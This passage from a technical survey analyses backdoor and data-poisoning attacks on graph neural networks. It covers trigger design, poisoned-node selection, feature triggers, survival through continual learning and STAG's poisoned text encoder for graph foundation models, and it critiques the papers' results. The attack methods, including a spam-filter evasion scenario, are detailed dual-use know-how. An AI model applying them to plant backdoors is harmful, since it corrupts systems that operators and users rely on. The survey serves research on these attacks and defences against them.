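With a budget of 1% of the graph's nodes and edges, the replica attack had average ASRs of 90% on ACM, 93% on DBLP and 89% on IMDB. UGBA reached 48%, 7% and 38%. The comparison favours HGBA because the budget counts every added node and edge, and HGBA adds only one edge per poisoned node, while the older attacks needed extra nodes to fit their triggers into a graph with several node types. Even so, SBA-Gen tied with HGBA on IMDB. On the ordinary graphs Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, HGBA's ASR reached 96%at most.

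### Choosing which nodes to poison

SBA and GTA poison nodes at random. Dai and colleagues argue that this wastes some of the limited number of poisoned nodes, since several may be near-duplicates that teach the model the same thing. UGBA instead selects nodes that are typical of different parts of the graph. The reasoning is that a trigger that can overcome a typical node's own features will probably work on similar nodes.

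The attacker first trains a GCN on the honest labels and takes the vector h_v that it computes for each node, which reflects both the node's features and its neighbourhood. For each class except the target, they take the unlabelled nodes that the GCN assigns to that class and divide them into K clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups vectors around central points. A node v in a cluster with centre h_c then gets the score

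m(v) = ‖h_v − h_c‖ + λ · deg(v).

The first part is small for typical nodes. The second part accounts for the damage a false label can do, which spreads to the node's neighbours and so is greater for well-connected nodes. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. If Δ_P is the poison budget and C the number of classes, the attacker takes Δ_P / ((C − 1)K) nodes from each cluster. On OGB-arxiv, with 160 poisoned nodes and 39 classes to cover, this is about four nodes per class.

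Dai and colleagues write that they select the nodes with the highest scores, but they almost certainly mean the lowest. The highest scores go to nodes that are far from the centre or have many neighbours, which are the nodes they argue against choosing.

Replacing UGBA's selection of poisoned nodes with a random one, and changing nothing else, lowered the ASR and made it vary more from run to run. The two-term loss also suggests this result, because poisoned nodes from every class have little in common apart from the trigger, so the model is less likely to link the false labels to anything else.

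### How many poisoned nodes an attack needs

Dai and colleagues measured how the older attacks depend on the budget by attacking an undefended GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv with three-node triggers.

| Poisoned nodes | ASR of SBA-Samp | ASR of SBA-Gen | ASR of GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
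| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

(For the same setting with 2,400 poisoned nodes, another of their tables puts the two SBA variants at 61% and 71%, so those figures are uncertain by some 15 points.)

With 80 poisoned nodes, the fixed subgraphs have no effect, while GTA works on more than a third of targets. Some of this advantage may not come from poisoning, since GTA's generator also learns to produce triggers that fool a surrogate model. GTA needs 2,400 poisoned nodes, or roughly one false label for every six true ones, to work on close to 95% of targets. An operator who audited even a small sample of the labels would probably find some of the false ones.

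UGBA had an ASR of 96.6% with 160 poisoned nodes, about one false label for every hundred true ones. This is an average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, which covers only GraphSAGE, the hardest of the three to attack. On GraphSAGE, UGBA reached 91.0% with 160 poisoned nodes and GTA reached 55.5%. GTA passes 91% somewhere between 800 and 2,400 poisoned nodes, so it needs between five and fifteen times as many as UGBA to match its ASR. On GAT, GTA reached 94.3% with 160 nodes, so careful selection could raise the ASR only slightly.

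The attacker also has to choose how many nodes the trigger contains. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's attack success rate was 83.0% with one trigger node and 98.9% with two, and triggers of three to five nodes did no better.

### What poisoning buys and what it costs

UGBA's lead over the evasion attacks TDGIA and AGIA gives some idea of how much poisoning helps an attack. The gap was widest against GNNGuard, a GNN that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. On OGB-arxiv, the evasion attacks each succeeded on about 42% of targets and UGBA on 96.9%. On Flickr, they each succeeded on about 56% and UGBA on 99.9%. Against a GCN that deletes dissimilar edges, the success rates on OGB-arxiv were 66% for the evasion attacks and 94% for UGBA.

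Poisoning has an advantage over evasion against a defended model because the poisoned model trains with its defence on and learns to use whatever part of the trigger gets through. An evasion attack has to fool a model that is already trained. The GNNGuard result probably overstates this advantage, because UGBA's triggers are designed to resemble their neighbours, which is the property GNNGuard checks. This resemblance must account for part of the gap, and a fairer test would give the evasion attacks the same disguise.

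The main drawbacks that come with this advantage are that the attacker must act before training and must corrupt labels. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* argues that attacks of this kind put blatantly wrong examples into the training set, where simple filtering can catch them. It proposes poisoning nodes without changing their labels, and selecting nodes based on the model's uncertainty about them. The false labels can also lower accuracy slightly. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA reduced clean accuracy from 65.5% to 64.1%, while GTA, with the same number of randomly chosen nodes, left it at 65.5%. False labels on typical nodes may do more damage than false labels on random ones, despite the degree term in the score.

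Poisoning also makes the attacker dependent on how the operator trains. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports a test of GTA, UGBA and Zhang and Dai's DPGBA on Pubmed, with triggers built on an ordinary GCN surrogate. The ASRs were 88% to 93% when the victim was a GAT trained on labels in the usual way. They fell to between 20% and 38% when the victim used prompt learning, in which the operator keeps a pretrained network frozen and trains only some small additional inputs and a classifier on top. The lower range is about what the target class might get on Pubmed without any trigger. The ASRs probably fell because the frozen layers never train on the poisoned nodes and so never learn to pass on the trigger's signal. However, the prompt-learning victim had an accuracy of only 43% even without poisoning, so few operators would choose it just to be safe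 from backdoors.

### Several target classes at once

So far the attacker has had a single target class. An attacker who could choose the class for each target node would be more dangerous. In *Attack by Yourself*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether UGBA allows this by giving it a separate generator for each target class and attacking models on Flickr, which has seven classes.

| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
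|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of UGBA | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |

With two target classes, the attack works almost as well as with one. With seven, it does only about ten points better than picking a class at random. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the generators, which are small networks that have no information about how different subgraphs affect different classes. The two-term loss suggests a further difficulty. With one target class, the model can treat any unusual neighbour as a sign of that class, but with seven it has to tell seven kinds of unusual neighbour apart, and it has only a limited number of poisoned nodes to learn each distinction from.

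To fix this, they take triggers from the graph itself. They cut out hundreds of small subgraphs, attach each one to a set of typical nodes, and measure how the predictions of a cleanly trained GCN shift. A subgraph that already pushes nodes towards class 4 becomes a trigger for class 4. Poisoned training then only has to strengthen seven associations that exist in the clean model, whereas UGBA had to create them. This makes the backdoor more like the neighbouring kind, and some of its effect would presumably survive retraining on clean data.

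### Targets that change before activation

A generated trigger fits the features that the target node had when the attacker computed the trigger. In a social network, the target may edit their profile before accepting the fake accounts' friend requests. Chen, Li and colleagues simulated this by computing triggers and then adding noise to the features of the target nodes and their neighbours. They drew the noise from the same distribution as the features and left the links unchanged.

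The ASRs of GTA and UGBA dropped substantially as the noise increased. SBA's ASR mostly fell only slightly, as expected, since its fixed subgraphs don't depend on the target. The ASR of HGBA's replica attack barely changed, going from 92.9% to 92.0% on DBLP, 88.9% to 88.7% on IMDB, and 89.7% to 91.6% on ACM. When the attacker connected their own account to the original trigger node instead, the ASR fell by two to seven points. Unlike the replica, that node has other neighbours, and their noise reaches the target through it.

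Tailoring a trigger to each node cannot be the whole explanation, because DPGBA also does this and kept a high ASR throughout. But its result is hard to interpret because its models were also much less accurate on clean nodes. One DPGBA model on ACM had an ASR of 100% but scored only 52% on clean nodes, against about 92% for the unpoisoned model, which suggests that it was assigning nodes to the target class whether or not they had a trigger.

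This limit matters less when the attacker can update the trigger. An attacker can rewrite the profiles of their fake accounts, and UGBA computes a new trigger in a fraction of a second. Drift is a serious obstacle only where trigger nodes cannot be changed after they are created, as with published papers or recorded transactions.

### Models that keep learning

The model can also change. The operator of a spam filter, for example, may keep training it on new data so that it stays useful as new kinds of accounts appear. Neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones, so they might also forget a backdoor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BadGCL* with models that learn a series of node classification tasks, each with two new classes. The attacker can interfere only with the first task. The operator then trains the model on clean data for the later tasks,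 using methods that protect what it has already learned.

Their CoraFull graph has 35 tasks. The results below are for one of these methods, PDGNNs, after the last task. In the easier test, the model is given the node's task and chooses between two classes. In the harder test, it chooses among all 70.

| Attack | ASR, task known | ASR, task unknown | Average accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
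| None | – | – | 78% |
| GTA | 50% | 3% | 16% |
| UGBA | 54% | 3% | 16% |
| BadGCL | 99% | 99% | 78% |

When the model is choosing between two classes, an ASR of 50% or 54% is close to chance, so little seems to be left of GTA or UGBA by the end of either test. But the last column makes it doubtful that ordinary updates removed these backdoors. Models poisoned with GTA or UGBA averaged 16% accuracy, compared with 78% for unpoisoned ones, so they had forgotten most of their legitimate tasks too. The low ASRs may therefore reflect this breakdown more than how long a backdoor lasts in a healthy model. It is unclear why poisoning the first of 35 tasks should do so much damage.

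BadGCL's own result does not have this problem, since its models were as accurate as clean ones. It works by making the backdoor hard to separate from knowledge that the operator wants to keep. Let L_cl be the model's loss on the clean first task, L_bd its loss on triggered nodes, and Φ the difference between them, so that

L_bd = L_cl + Φ.

The operator's method keeps L_cl low through all the later tasks. If Φ also stays small, L_bd must stay low, and the backdoor survives. How quickly Φ changes during training depends on the difference between the gradients of the two losses. The attacker therefore trains a clean model on the first task, freezes it, and searches for a trigger whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient. A second objective keeps the trigger's effect on a node's vector steady from one message-passing layer to the next. Without this objective,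 the ASR in the harder test was 92%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that protecting a model against forgetting can also protect a backdoor, and they found the same pattern on other graphs and with other methods of protection. However, their attacker is much stronger than the usual gray-box attacker. This attacker knows the architecture and the learning method, controls the loss and the weight updates throughout the first task, and fine-tunes the model to implant the trigger. A supplier who hands over a model for the operator to update fits this description. A spammer who can only add fake accounts and file false reports would have to rely on the operator's own training to implant the trigger, so BadGCL's 99% does not apply to that case.

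## Triggers written into a node's own features

In the attacks described so far, a neighbour carries the signal that activates the backdoor. With a feature trigger, the target node carries the signal itself. The attacker changes some of the node's own features and leaves the graph's edges as they were. The spammer would not need fake friends and would instead add certain words to the spam account's profile. The filter would let the account through because it was trained on poisoned profiles that associate these words with ordinary accounts.

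Pan and Chen describe every backdoor attack on a graph as turning the matrices A and X into A + ΔA and X + ΔX, usually with some labels changed. For a feature trigger, ΔA is zero, and ΔX is non-zero only in the rows of the triggered nodes and the columns of the chosen features.

### Who could plant one

The most plausible attacker is the node's owner, such as a spammer editing their own profile or a researcher writing their own abstract, since a stranger can rarely edit a node's features. The exception is a stranger who can edit the stored data. *PerCBA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical crime prediction system whose records someone has tampered with, so that later records containing the trigger pass as normal. Even an owner may not control every feature. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that changing a credit record in a financial network is impractical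 and would probably alert regulators.

The attacker also has to write the trigger into training nodes. One spam account is enough to use the backdoor, but planting it may take dozens of accounts that end up in the training set. A spammer could register those accounts and behave well until moderators label them "ordinary". Most of the attacks below instead choose the best nodes to poison from the whole graph, which assumes that the attacker can edit any profile. That assumption fits an insider or a dataset supplier better than an account holder.

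### How the change reaches the prediction

Take the node v from the earlier example, with two neighbours, a and b, that have no other links. Without a trigger node, v has degree 3 and its neighbours have degree 2, counting self-loops. In two layers, v's own features can stay at v both times, or go to a neighbour and come back. Their total weight in v's prediction is

(S²)_vv = S_vv² + S_va² + S_vb² = 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 ≈ 0.444.

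In the network without its ReLU, changing v's features by Δx therefore changes its scores by 0.444 · Δx W̃. For an injected node's features, the factor was only 0.265. In the earlier example, feature f2 had a weight of 3 for class 3, so adding f2 to v itself raises class 3's score by 1.33. The injected node needed both f2 and f4 to raise it by as much.

An owner can also remove features. If v has feature f1, which has a weight of 2 for class 1, deleting it lowers class 1's score by 0.89. An injected node can't delete anything from v, so it has to outweigh f1 instead.

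Injected nodes give the attacker more freedom than feature triggers do. The attacker can give an injected node any combination of features, whereas v's features still have to describe v. The attacker can also link several trigger nodes to v, but v has only one set of features to change. A feature trigger disturbs nearby nodes more. In this example, v's features reach a and b with a weight of 0.340, compared with 0.125 for the features of an injected node linked to v.

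The higher weight also helps during training, because each poisoned node moves the model's parameters further towards responding to the trigger. But a feature trigger often uses words that also appear in many clean documents, which makes it harder to learn.

The effect also depends on the architecture. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors, so it should be especially easy to attack with feature triggers. Yang, Li and colleagues found this pattern with PerCBA, which had average success rates over five graphs of 86% on GraphSAGE, 69% on GCN and 54% on GAT. In Dai and colleagues' tests, however, GraphSAGE was the hardest of the three to attack with injected triggers.

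### Does it matter which features change?

Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) proposed one of the first feature triggers for node classification in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. They overwrote a fixed number of a node's features, relabeled the node and trained on it. To choose the features, they used GraphLIME, a tool that estimates which of a node's features matter most to a model's prediction. They compared three choices of features on a GAT.

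| Features overwritten | ASR on Cora | ASR on CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Most important | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| Least important | 84.2% | 96.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use the least important features, which a defender is less likely to notice. The attacker may not need GraphLIME, since random features worked slightly better on both graphs in the table. This makes sense if the model is learning the trigger from false labels, because an important feature is already associated with another class in clean nodes.

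Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, ran this attack as a baseline on the same two graphs and got much weaker results. On a GAT, its ASR was 75% on Cora and 40% on CiteSeer. Clean accuracy on Cora fell by 20 points, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported a loss of about two points at most. The two teams split the data differently and may have used different poison budgets. A fixed feature pattern seems to be sensitive to such choices.

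### Feature triggers that also edit edges

*Feature-Based Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem similar to the loss of accuracy on Cora. Like the attack by Xu and colleagues, the paper's attack, NFTA, writes a trigger into node features and relabels the poisoned nodes, and it doesn't need the model's parameters. But the triggers distorted the dataset's features so much that the model had trouble classifying both poisoned and clean nodes. Poisoned nodes no longer resembled their neighbours, and message passing spread the mismatched features among them.

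According to *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, NFTA addresses this problem by also pruning links between nodes with low similarity, so that the nodes that remain linked are more alike. NFTA therefore changes both features and structure, although *HeteroHBA* (2025), a paper on a later backdoor attack, lists it among attacks that leave the structure unchanged.

Cutting links also helps the attacker by giving v's own features more weight. The weight rises from 0.444 to 0.5 if v loses one of its two neighbours, and to 1 if it loses both. To exploit this, PerCBA poisons isolated nodes where it can and removes all links from any others it selects. An account owner could remove links by unfriending people, but an author can't stop other papers from citing theirs.

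Dong and colleagues combine pruning with limits on how the features may change. Their attack, ABARC, ranks a node's features with GNNExplainer, another tool for explaining predictions, and sets the most important ones to a single shared value. It starts from the average of those features and raises the value as far as three limits allow:

- The cosine similarity between the node's old and new features must stay above a threshold.
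- The value must lie within the range that the feature takes in the data.
- The value must be of the right type, so that a whole number, for example, stays a whole number.

In their example, a paper has ten features, each of which is 1 if the paper contains a certain keyword and 0 if not. The three most important features have an average of 0.67, because the paper contains two of the three keywords. No paper can contain 0.67 of a keyword, so the attacker raises all three values to 1. The whole trigger amounts to adding one keyword, and the similarity to the original paper is 0.82. ABARC then cuts the paper's links to two neighbours with a similarity of 0 and keeps its links to two others, with similarities of 0.67 and 0.82. (The text says that ABARC prunes the links to neighbours above the similarity threshold, but the example and the formula both prune those below it.)

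The experiments used a much larger trigger than the example. It covered 30% of all features, which is 430 words on Cora. ABARC's success rates were between 96% and 100% on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, with clean accuracy at most 1.9 points lower. If a document has n distinct words and the attacker adds words until it has m, the similarity between the two versions is √(n/m). To stay above the experiments' threshold of 0.5, a document that ends up with 430 words must have started with more than 107, but a typical Cora paper has about 18. The threshold and the trigger size therefore seem incompatible on 0/1 features. Dong and colleagues may have rescaled the features or applied the limit loosely. They also report that thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to the success rate, which suggests that the limit seldom restricted the trigger.

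### Copying features from the target class

A simpler way to keep feature values plausible is to copy them from a real node. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, with an attack called CGBA. The attacker finds the target-class node with the most links, takes its largest feature values, and writes them into the same positions in the poisoned nodes. The poisoned nodes also belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

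The attack's success depends heavily on which feature positions the attacker changes. The table shows success rates on ChebNet, another type of GNN, averaged over all target classes. In the last column, the attacker writes the same values into random positions.

| Graph | Original positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 35% |
| CiteSeer | 99% | 51% |
| PubMed | 89% | 73% |
| Flickr | 99% | 36% |

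This differs from what Xu and colleagues found, probably because of the labels. A false label forces the model to learn the trigger. When the label is true, the node's ordinary features already explain it, so the model learns little from a meaningless pattern. A high value in its original position, however, is evidence for the target class, and training only has to strengthen that association.

Other tests by Xing and colleagues support this explanation. The largest feature values made better triggers than random ones, and the smallest made the worst, though Cora and CiteSeer were too sparse for this comparison. Taking the values from the node with the fewest links made no consistent difference, so the attacker's choice of features matters and the source node's number of links does not. When the source node has too few non-zero features, CGBA fills the rest of the trigger with random values.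 A trigger covering 5% of Cora's features has about 72 words, and much of it is probably this filler.

Copying also makes it harder to tell how much the backdoor contributes, because even a clean model may misclassify a document that takes on the strongest features of another class.

The AAAI paper *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* describes an attack, also called CGBA, that learns its trigger instead of copying it. The attack averages GraphLIME's importance scores over the poisoned nodes, takes the features with the highest averages, and optimises one set of values for those features against a surrogate model. The loss penalises values that make a poisoned node too different from its neighbours or from its original features. *Stealthy graph backdoor attack based on feature trigger*, by Chen, Bin and Zhao, also optimises a feature trigger under constraints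 meant to keep it invisible. Its best success rates were 83% on Polblogs, 89% on Cora and 87% on CiteSeer.

### SPEAR: changing a few features and no edges

SPEAR uses a pure feature trigger, changing only a few node features and leaving every edge alone. Ding and colleagues reason that most attacks are detectable because of their malicious edges, since an edge is either present or absent, while a change to a feature can be small. The attack involves choosing which nodes to poison, which features to change and what values to give them.

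**Nodes.** The attacker trains a GCN on the clean labels and measures how uncertain it is about each unlabelled node:

H(v) = −Σ_c P_v(c) log P_v(c),

where P_v(c) is the probability that the GCN gives to class c. H is zero when the GCN is sure of one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. From each predicted class, the attacker poisons the nodes with the highest H and relabels them to the target class. Ding and colleagues argue that a node with a clear class has features that compete with the trigger, which makes the trigger harder to learn, and that uncertain nodes do less damage to clean accuracy when mislabelled.

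UGBA does nearly the opposite and poisons typical nodes. The two-term loss somewhat supports this choice. An uncertain node needs only a weak push to reach the target class, so a model could fit such nodes without learning a trigger strong enough to move a typical one. Each method beat random selection in its designers' own tests, but those tests don't compare the two.

**Features.** SPEAR changes the same features on every node, because a trigger that moved around would be harder to learn. To rank the features, the attacker measures how well the clean GCN predicts the known labels when it sees only a subset R of them:

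r(R) = T − Σ_{v in V_L} ℓ(f(x_v^R), y_v).

Here x_v^R is v's feature vector restricted to R (the GCN sees the neighbours through the same subset), ℓ is the cross-entropy, and T is a constant. The importance of feature m is the average improvement from adding it:

φ(m) = (1/d) Σ_R [r(R ∪ {m}) − r(R)] / C(d − 1, |R|),

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over all subsets R that don't contain m, and C(d − 1, |R|) is the number of subsets of the same size as R. This is a Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players in a game, applied to features. The attacker ranks the features by φ, leaves out any that are too sensitive to change, and takes as many from the top as the budget allows. On Cora the sum would have 2^1432 terms, so in practice the attacker has to estimate φ from a sample.

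**Values.** A small neural network then generates a change for each node. Its input, h_v, is not v's own feature vector but a combination of the features of v and the nodes around it. The node's new features are

τ_v = x_v + T_θ(h_v),

where T_θ is the generator and its output is zero outside the chosen features. Ding and colleagues train the generator and a surrogate in alternation, as UGBA does. They got the best results when the surrogate itself computed h_v. Training took about 8 seconds on Pubmed and 20 on OGB-arxiv, roughly a fifth of what UGBA needed.

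### Budgets and results

SPEAR's poison budget is under 1% of the training nodes, and 0.5% for the results below without a defense. It may change 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is more. OGB-arxiv has only 128 features, so the limit there is five, or almost 4%.

| Graph | Features changed | ASR of SPEAR | ASR of UGBA | Clean accuracy with SPEAR | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
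| Cora | about 29 of 1,433 | 98.9% | 96.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Pubmed | 10 of 500 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 5 of 128 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 66.9% | 65.6% |

Against undefended models, a feature trigger can work about as well as three injected nodes whose features the attacker chooses freely. This comparison used a GCN as the victim, but on OGB-arxiv SPEAR also reached 97% on GAT and 98% on GraphSAGE.

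The attack still works with much smaller budgets. With 0.05% of the training graph poisoned (about eight nodes on Pubmed and 68 on OGB-arxiv), the ASR stayed above 89%. Ding and colleagues also cut the feature budget until the attacker could change only one of OGB-arxiv's 128 features, and they describe the attack as still highly effective. Their plot of these results starts at 89%, so the ASR was presumably at least that high.

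Such results from so few false labels suggest that poisoning only partly explains the attack's success. SPEAR picks the features that a clean GCN relies on most, so some of its changes would probably cause an unpoisoned model to misclassify nodes too.

Ding and colleagues also tested attacks in which most features cannot be changed, as might be the case with credit records. With 95% of the features locked, SPEAR's ASR was still 95% to 96% on all three graphs, while UGBA's fell to 92% on Cora, 72% on Pubmed and 70% on OGB-arxiv. An attacker who injects nodes benefits from choosing their features freely, and a platform that fixes most fields of a new profile removes much of that advantage.

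### What the ablations show

Ding and colleagues replaced each of SPEAR's three components in turn. Choosing nodes or features at random lowered the ASR, and choosing features at random lowered it more on graphs with more features. These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that careful positioning didn't improve their triggers. Their trigger was a fixed pattern that the model had to learn from scratch, while SPEAR's generator uses what the model has already learned about the features.

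Changing the generator's input had the largest effect. When an ordinary neural network that ignores the neighbours computed this input, the ASR fell by 22 points on Cora, 4 on Pubmed and 1 on OGB-arxiv. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference on Cora to its simple local structure and high homophily, which make neighbours more informative. Homophily can't be the main reason, since Pubmed's is nearly as high. In the full version, the backdoored surrogate computes the input, so the test removes the influence of the surrogate's trained weights as well as information about the neighbours. The loss of those weights may explain as much of the 22-point drop as the loss of neighbour information.

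### A sign error in the similarity loss

Limiting the number of changed features doesn't limit how far each one moves. SPEAR therefore adds a loss that should keep a poisoned node similar to its original self. As printed, it is

L_sim = Σ_{v in V_P} −log(1 + α(1 − cos(x_v, τ_v))),

where V_P is the set of poisoned nodes, cos is the cosine similarity and α sets the strength of the term. The generator minimises this loss together with the attack loss. If the features don't change, the cosine is 1 and the loss is 0. If the new features are orthogonal to the old ones, the cosine is 0 and the loss is −log(1 + α), which is lower. Minimising the printed formula therefore rewards large changes, the opposite of its stated purpose. Removing the minus sign would fix it.

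This may be a misprint. The results came from whichever version is in the released code, which ICT-FinD-Lab's *SPEAR* repository describes as built on UGBA. The undefended results probably don't depend on the sign. They use α = 0.1, so the term can vary by at most log 1.2, or 0.18, per poisoned node, while the cross-entropy can reach several units. The sign matters more for the claim that SPEAR's changes are subtle, because if the code matches the formula, nothing in the training limits their size.

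### What a changed feature would mean in practice

All these attacks edit a matrix of numbers directly, whereas a real attacker edits a profile or a document that the operator's software then turns into numbers. Whether a trigger is possible outside the laboratory therefore depends on how that software works.

Word indicators are the easiest case because the attacker can set a feature to 1 by adding the word to the document and to 0 by deleting it. ABARC keeps to these two values through its limit on types, and the AAAI attack does so on CiteSeer by rounding its trigger to 0 or 1 at the end. Ding and colleagues criticise NFTA for relying on binary features, but their own attack, SPEAR, adds an arbitrary real number to each chosen feature, and they describe no rounding. On 0/1 features this would produce values that no document has, which a defender could find by listing the values in each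 column.

Chen, Peng and colleagues treated Cora's features as binary in their neighbouring backdoor, but the AAAI attack treats them as continuous. The difference probably arises because software often divides each row by its total, which turns ones into fractions. Adding a word then lowers the values of all the others, so an attacker can't change one feature alone.

Averaged word embeddings are harder still. In OGB-arxiv, a paper's features are the average of the vectors e(w) of its words w. If a paper with n words has features x and its author adds m words, w₁ to w_m, the features change by

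x′ − x = (1/(n + m)) Σ_i (e(w_i) − x).

Each added word changes nearly all 128 features. To change only one, the author would have to find words whose effects on the other 127 cancel out. The author would also need many such words, since a single word added to a 150-word abstract makes up only 1/151 of the average. No text can push a feature beyond its most extreme value in any single word's vector. SPEAR's success with one feature of OGB-arxiv therefore shows how sensitive the model is, but an author couldn't make the same change by editing text.

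Injected nodes pose a similar problem, since each needs a text that produces the features the attacker wants, but the attacker can write that text from scratch. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) tested how much this freedom matters by running GTA, UGBA and a third attack against GraphCLIP, a model that combines a graph encoder with a language model. All three did well on Cora and CiteSeer when they could optimise the trigger nodes' features, but had trouble keeping both the ASR and clean accuracy high when they could use only the trigger's structure.

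### Trigger phrases

When nodes carry text, the attacker can also start from that text. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies graph foundation models, which are trained to be reused across many graphs and tasks. The models it attacks represent graphs and text in a shared space. For example, one turns each node and its surroundings into a vector and assigns the node to the class whose written description has the nearest vector.

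The STAG attack inserts a fixed phrase into the text of each poisoned node and also links trigger nodes to it, eight by default. The poisoned nodes keep their correct labels. Any author can add a phrase, but STAG also requires the attacker to supply the encoder that turns text into vectors, which is much harder to arrange. The encoder contains a soft prompt, a series of 20 learned vectors placed before every text, which the attacker tunes so that texts with the phrase land near the target class. Across four graphs and three models, STAG's success rates ranged from 92% to 100% at a poison rate of 40%, far above the budgets of the other attacks.

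Lin and colleagues also had to turn optimised features into text for the trigger nodes. They ask a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for five descriptions that match the style of the target class and keep important words from the target node's text, then use the one whose vector is closest to the optimised features. Because the match is never exact, they train the trigger to work even after the worst possible shift of a limited size in its features. On Cora, the resulting text had a perplexity of 58, close to the 53 of clean text, where perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Triggers from PoisonPrompt, an older attack on language models that they adapted for comparison, had a perplexity of about 67,000.

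Neither the phrase nor the trigger nodes achieved much alone. Lin and colleagues measured how often an attacked node's vector ended up closer to the target class than to its true class. On Cora with GraphCLIP, this happened for 6% of nodes in a clean model, 5% with only the phrase, 6% with only the trigger nodes and 97% with the full attack. They say the phrase fails because it changes the text without moving the vector that the graph encoder produces. But in their set-up a node's features are computed from its text, so the phrase should move that vector at least a little. Perhaps a few added words are too small a part of the text to matter. The result is discouraging for the spammer who can edit only their own profile, since the phrase is the one part of STAG they could easily use.

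## How distance, depth and degree limit a trigger

A feature trigger changes the target node's own features, and most injected trigger nodes link directly to the target. An attacker cannot always do either. In a social network, for example, the target user may refuse friend requests from strangers, but one of their friends may accept every request, so the attacker can attach the trigger to the friend instead. Whether the trigger still works depends on its distance from the target, the number of layers in the model, and the number of links each node along the way has.

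### The hop limit

In a message-passing network, each layer computes a node's new vector from the previous layer's vectors for that node and its neighbours. Let h_v^(l) be node v's vector after l layers, with h_v^(0) = x_v, the features of v. Then h_v^(l) depends only on the features of nodes within l hops of v. This is true for l = 0 by definition. If it is true for l − 1, the vectors that layer l uses to compute h_v^(l) depend only on the features of nodes within l − 1 hops of v or of one of its neighbours, and all of those nodes are within l hops of v. By induction, it is true for every l.

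In a model with L layers, the features of a node more than L hops from v cannot affect v's prediction, whatever the weights. Poisoning changes only the weights, so it cannot remove this limit. The limit applies to the trigger when the attacker uses it, but the poisoned nodes can be anywhere in the graph because the model applies the same weights to every node.

The GCN is a small exception to the L-hop limit. Its mixing weight S_ij depends on the degrees of both i and j, so a new node L + 1 hops from v raises the degree of the node it links to, which changes how much that node's features count at v. The new node's own features have no effect. A new node L + 2 or more hops away does not affect v at all. The exception does not apply to GAT or the averaging version of GraphSAGE, because their mixing weights depend only on the node that receives the messages and its neighbours.

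### Models without a hop limit

The hop limit depends on the number of message-passing rounds, which can differ from the number of layers. *HOPPER* (Herath, Gopakumar and Sahu, 2026) builds on models that spread features over many hops before processing them, so their reach does not depend on the number of nonlinear layers. If its coefficients are fixed, HOPPER's basic operator gives zero weight at step k to any node more than k hops away. But the model computes those coefficients from a summary of the whole graph, and an attention term can add information from any node. Herath and colleagues therefore note that the model as a whole need not be local.

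Graph transformers mostly drop the limit on purpose. Of the ten earlier designs that Yun, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, compare with their own, nine use some form of global attention, in which every node can draw on every other. A trigger anywhere in the graph could then reach the target, though it would have to compete with all the other nodes for attention. Several of these designs also give each node a positional encoding, such as its entries in the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the whole graph, and a distant new link can change those too. HopFormer restores a limit by letting each attention head see only a set number of hops. (It turns every edge into a node of its own, so one friendship counts as two hops.)

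Some models add a virtual node linked to every real node, which puts any two nodes within two hops of each other. Others use learned rewiring, in which the model adds links between nodes. This is perhaps more useful to an attacker, who could design a trigger's features so that the model links the trigger to the target. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, the models usually attacked in backdoor tests, use neither method.

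### Altered paths and altered features

Within the limit, a trigger can change v's vector in two ways, which Pan and Chen separate for a network without its ReLU. Let π_vu = (S^L)_vu be the weight of node u's features at v in the clean graph, and let π′_vu be the same weight in the attacked graph. The change in v's vector is

Δh_v = Σ_u (π′_vu − π_vu) x_u + Σ_u π′_vu Δx_u.

This follows from subtracting the old vector, Σ_u π_vu x_u, from the new one, Σ_u π′_vu (x_u + Δx_u), and collecting terms. The first sum comes from altered paths and the second from altered features.

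A pure feature trigger leaves the paths alone, so only the second sum remains. With two leaf neighbours, a and b, and two layers, that sum is 0.444 Δx_v, as before. For an injected node u, it is convenient to treat u as already present in the clean graph but without links. Everything then falls into the first sum:

Δh_v ≈ 0.265 x_u − 0.075 (x_a + x_b) − 0.007 x_v.

The trigger adds its own features and also lowers the weights of a and b from 0.340 to 0.265. Even a trigger node with no features would therefore weaken the evidence from v's friends.

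The shift must also point the right way. Let w_c be the classifier's weights for class c, p_c the probability it currently gives that class at v, and w̄ = Σ_c p_c w_c the average of the class weights under those probabilities. Pan and Chen show that a small shift can lower the loss for the target class t only if

(w_t − w̄) · Δh_v > 0.

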